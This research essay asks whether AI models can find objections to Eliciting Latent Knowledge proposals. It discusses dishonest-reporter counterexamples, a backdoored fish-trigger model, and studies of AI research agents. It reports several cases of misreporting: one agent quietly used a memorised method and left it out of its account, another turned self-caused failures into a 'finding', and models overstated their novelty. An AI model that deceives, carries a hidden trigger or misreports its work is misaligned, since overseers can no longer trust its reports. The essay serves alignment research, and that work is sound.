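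Another entry lets the predictor pass some of its work to a second AI that reasons in human concepts. The reporter translates the predictor's state into those concepts, and the setup is meant to give the predictor useful help only if the translation is honest. But the reporter could describe an invented world containing a computer whose output determines what happens next. If that computer is running a calculation the predictor needs, the second AI will do the calculation. The predictor then gets its help from a description that has almost nothing to do with the vault, and this failure doesn't involve simulating a viewer's beliefs.

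Even this last counterexample fits ARC's general advice to assume that you "get what you train for", so someone sorting objections into categories that broad would find almost nothing new. Categories that are too narrow would count near-repeats as new. For example, some entrants proposed penalising a reporter if another model could reconstruct the video from the parts of the predictor the reporter had read. ARC replied with a counterexample very close to its older one about robbers who tamper with the camera first. It called the two "not technically the same counterexample, although they have identical structure", and wasn't sure whether such entries deserved a prize. Anyone grading a model's objections should decide how to count such cases before reading the objections.

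The grades don't measure whether an objection is valid. A bad objection is more likely to be original, because other people are less likely to have published it.

### How original people were

The Alignment Research Center's ELK contest gives a rough idea of how original people are on the same problem. Most entrants acted as builders, although the center also offered money for proposals that came with new counterexamples. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that 25 people submitted 30 distinct proposals in that round, and that eight people shared $70,000.

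The Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported that most of the 197 proposals in its contest explored approaches it had already considered, and that it had underestimated how much they would converge. Several contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC. ARC awarded prizes to 32 proposals, so about 16% survived every known counterexample in its judgement. This figure is rough because ARC's standards varied, and ARC warned that the lack of a prize wasn't a reliable sign of an idea's value.

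The contest entrants had studied a long technical report and had a financial reason to be original. If a model's objections to ELK proposals are mostly familiar, that alone doesn't make it worse than a capable human newcomer. But we can't judge from the contest how often people invent new objections, because ARC did most of the breaking.

### What a breaker that only matches is worth

A model that never gets past the second grade can recognise that a known objection defeats a new proposal, but it can't invent a new one. Such a model could still have saved ARC and the contest entrants a good deal of work, because most entries didn't win a prize and known counterexamples defeated many of them. Entrants could also have used it to check their proposals before submitting them.

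Matching a proposal to a known counterexample takes more understanding than looking it up in a list. One commenter on the ELK report had sent ARC two rough proposals. ARC thought its existing counterexamples were meant to cover them, and the commenter posted the proposals to find out why. One was to reward the AI for having concepts that people would recognise when they examined its network. The reply was that this fails because of the counterexample about gradient descent being more efficient than science. A predictor restricted to human concepts might predict less well, and people would then have an incentive to use an unrestricted one.

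The commenter asked why this objection didn't defeat every proposal, since any method that favours an honest reporter over a dishonest one that needs less compute will use some extra compute. The answer was that training the reporter might take only about 10% as much compute as training the predictor. Doubling that to 20% may be acceptable, while restricting the predictor could damage the whole system. Without this distinction, a breaker would have applied the objection to far too many proposals.

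The commenter's other proposal had the AI build a much smaller model to do the same prediction and reporting. The commenter hoped that a human simulator would build a bad one, because it is hard for a small model to imitate a larger one's reasoning. The person who answered the first question wasn't sure which counterexample covered this proposal and put off replying. A model that could explain which known counterexample applied, and why, would have been useful even without any new ideas.

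A breaker may keep repeating an objection after the builder has dealt with it. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a study by Ahmad and colleagues in which AI agents wrote and reviewed research for twelve weeks. Reviewers that read only the text found the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. The corrected drafts acknowledged the limitation, and the reviewers couldn't tell an acknowledged limitation from a hidden flaw. A model that has memorised ELK's counterexamples could easily make the same mistake with a proposal that mentions one in order to answer it.

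A matching breaker is also least useful for proposals that avoid every objection in the catalogue, which is where builders most need help. It will find nothing wrong with such a proposal, whether the proposal is sound or has an unfamiliar flaw.

### Separating recall from discovery

The simplest precaution is to use proposals published after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data end. The model then can't repeat objections to the proposal from memory, but it can still apply objections made to earlier proposals. Such tests also go out of date quickly. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training method as good as one in a paper that the models hadn't seen. Newer models released before the write-up was finished showed signs of having memorised the paper. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, searched the starting code for the method's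 name and partly rebuilt the method. It never mentioned the method when describing its own work. A breaker's reasoning and search history are therefore worth reading as well as its final account.

A better source is an unpublished proposal. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers and had the original authors grade the results. Researchers could test a breaker similarly by supplying an unpublished proposal for which they had already found a counterexample. They might favour their own counterexample over an equally good one, a bias Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge as possible in their graders, so a second expert should assess any failure story that differs from the researchers' own. Reading a failure story takes much less time than reviewing a paper, so the sample could be larger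 than two.

Researchers could also withhold counterexamples from a model's training data and see whether the model finds them. The published ELK counterexamples can't be used this way unless someone trains a model without them. But the Alignment Research Center (ARC) said it wouldn't post all the contest entries, so it may have proposals that no model has seen. Since most entries resembled ideas ARC already had, these proposals would mainly test whether a model can match a known objection to unfamiliar wording.

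Blind sorting is probably the best test for the top two grades. Experts would receive failure stories by people and models, all rewritten in the same style, and grade each one by comparing it with a catalogue of published counterexamples.

A model could help with the comparison. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a checker that splits a research proposal into separate claims, retrieves similar claims from earlier papers and rates from 1 to 5 how completely each one covers the new claim. A stronger model then gives a verdict based on the ratings. To test the checker, they disguised 95 published papers as new proposals, in versions ranging from a simple change of voice to a restatement from a different theoretical starting point. The checker caught 367 of the 380 disguised versions and named the right source for all but one of those. It wrongly rejected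 about six of 400 ideas that the earlier papers didn't contain.

A failure story could be split into claims in the same way, which would suit the four grades. The claims might be what the bad reporter does, why training favours it, and what must be true of the world. If only the first is already in the catalogue, the story is probably a variant. Checking a failure story is harder than the disguise test in one respect, because the source in that test was always among at most 20 papers. ARC's catalogue is also short, but the forum discussions that would also need searching are long.

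Simply asking a model whether an idea is new seems much less reliable. On a benchmark of 1,381 research ideas, *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) found that models gave reasons much like the experts' but quite different novelty scores. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that an automated judge gave AI-written hypotheses novelty scores 18% higher on average than those of human scientists. The researchers interpret this as a result about the judge and don't conclude that the AI hypotheses were more novel.

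### Completing safety papers

The closest existing test of whether models can recover withheld objections is in a 2026 forum post on whether they can "autocomplete" AI safety papers. Models saw only the main finding of each of four recent papers and had up to 64 attempts to propose the missing experiments. Many of these experiments were controls, which are run to rule out other explanations of a result, so predicting them is much like predicting objections. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether proposals matched the missing experiments, with instructions to be strict.

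With 64 attempts each, the seven models together recovered all 8 hidden findings from one paper and 10 of 12 from another, but only 2 of 7 from the hardest. GPT-5.5 did best overall, recovering an average of about 21 of the 36 hidden findings.

The hardest paper was about a model trained on a mixture of harmless recipes and poisonous fish recipes. It seemed well behaved in ordinary tests but gave harmful answers when a prompt mentioned fish or the sea. The models being tested proposed the obvious next steps, such as changing the proportion of poisonous recipes. None connected the result to inoculation prompting, the technique of asking a model to behave badly during training so that it won't learn to do so in general. When the researchers revealed one finding about this technique, three leading models proposed its nearest extension in roughly a quarter of runs, but they never proposed two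 of the others.

A commenter noticed that the post listed Claude Haiku 4.5 as having memorised a paper that came out two months after the model did. The post's author admitted to using the wrong cutoff dates. The original check had only asked models whether they recognised the paper, and a weak model may say yes when it doesn't. A new check asked the models to guess the authors' surnames from the title, and none got any right for that paper. The commenter doubted that any of the models had memorised any of the four papers, and suggested instead asking a model to recall everything it can from a title and author list, then comparing its answer with guesses from a model too old to know the paper.

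The commenter was more worried about the small samples. There were only four papers, with four runs for each combination of model, paper and number of attempts, so the ranking of the models means little. The answer key also makes originality hard to measure, because a model would get no credit for proposing an excellent control that the paper's authors had missed. Some of the unmatched proposals for the hardest paper looked reasonable, including one to see whether testers could find the fish trigger without access to the training data.

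### The case that models mostly reuse ideas

In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI published tests of six recent models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. An earlier round of these tests was slightly more encouraging for breakers. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into usable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit for the models it was testing so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then treated these failures as a key finding about the models. A breaker could similarly mistake a flaw in its own test case for a flaw in the proposal.

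Owen and Bye's experiment tested invention more directly. The two models that hadn't seen the paper each had 3,000 GPU hours, and the better one achieved at most 15% of the human method's improvement after the researchers adjusted for its slower training. Both models overstated the novelty of their methods and barely acknowledged the earlier work they had used, so a breaker's claim to have found a new objection deserves little weight.

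Models also seem to favour one kind of idea. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) identified a few earlier works that probably inspired each of 11,683 published papers, then asked nine models for a new idea based on the same works. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas started from a need to connect separate lines of research, compared with 12% of the human ideas. The human ideas were spread more evenly over other starting points, such as a missing explanation or an overlooked risk of failure. The prompt told the models to look for gaps across the papers, which may have caused part of the difference. A breaker asked to look for a failure might behave differently.

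The agents in the study Maier describes also produced few new concepts. Of their 125 main studies on continual learning (teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones), 20% introduced something new, such as a method or a measure, compared with 90% of 166 human papers. This comparison favours people because the human papers had all been accepted at major conferences. Most of the agents' studies diagnosed a problem without proposing a solution, which is a weakness in a researcher but close to a breaker's job.

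### The case that models can find something new

Some of the strongest evidence that models do more than repeat known ideas is a by-product of Liu and colleagues' experiment. To get new ideas for testing their checker, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 3,000 proposals based on 30 papers from 2025. They found that 407 of the proposals, or about 14%, contained a contribution that was missing from the most similar earlier papers but present in papers published after the model's cutoff. Another model made these comparisons, and many of the contributions were probably obvious next steps, but Sonnet couldn't have recalled them from papers that didn't exist yet.

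Kirgis and colleagues' experiment is encouraging for breakers in particular, even though the authors firmly rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Because the drafts were new, the reviewers couldn't have read anyone's objections to them. They were probably applying familiar kinds of criticism, such as that a dataset was too small, which would put their objections in the second grade.

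Other positive results apply less well to finding objections. *ScientistTwo* (2026) reports that an automated research system improved on the best human methods for 80.4% of its target problems, but that system could measure whether each idea worked. In *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* (2026), people rated models' ideas as more original than human ones. But those were product ideas, which people also judged on whether they were useful and worth investing in, whereas an objection has to defeat a proposal.

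These studies make it likely that current models can apply known objections to new proposals and will sometimes produce a variant. There is much less reason to expect objections of the fourth grade, and nobody has looked for them systematically. How much this matters depends on where new ELK objections come from. The human simulator that detects a test combines an old bad reporter with a hidden signal, and hidden signals already appear in the steganography counterexample. If most new objections are combinations like this, a model that tends to connect existing ideas could be quite useful as a breaker. The invented world with a computer in the corner is harder to assemble from earlier counterexamples, and such a model might never produce it.
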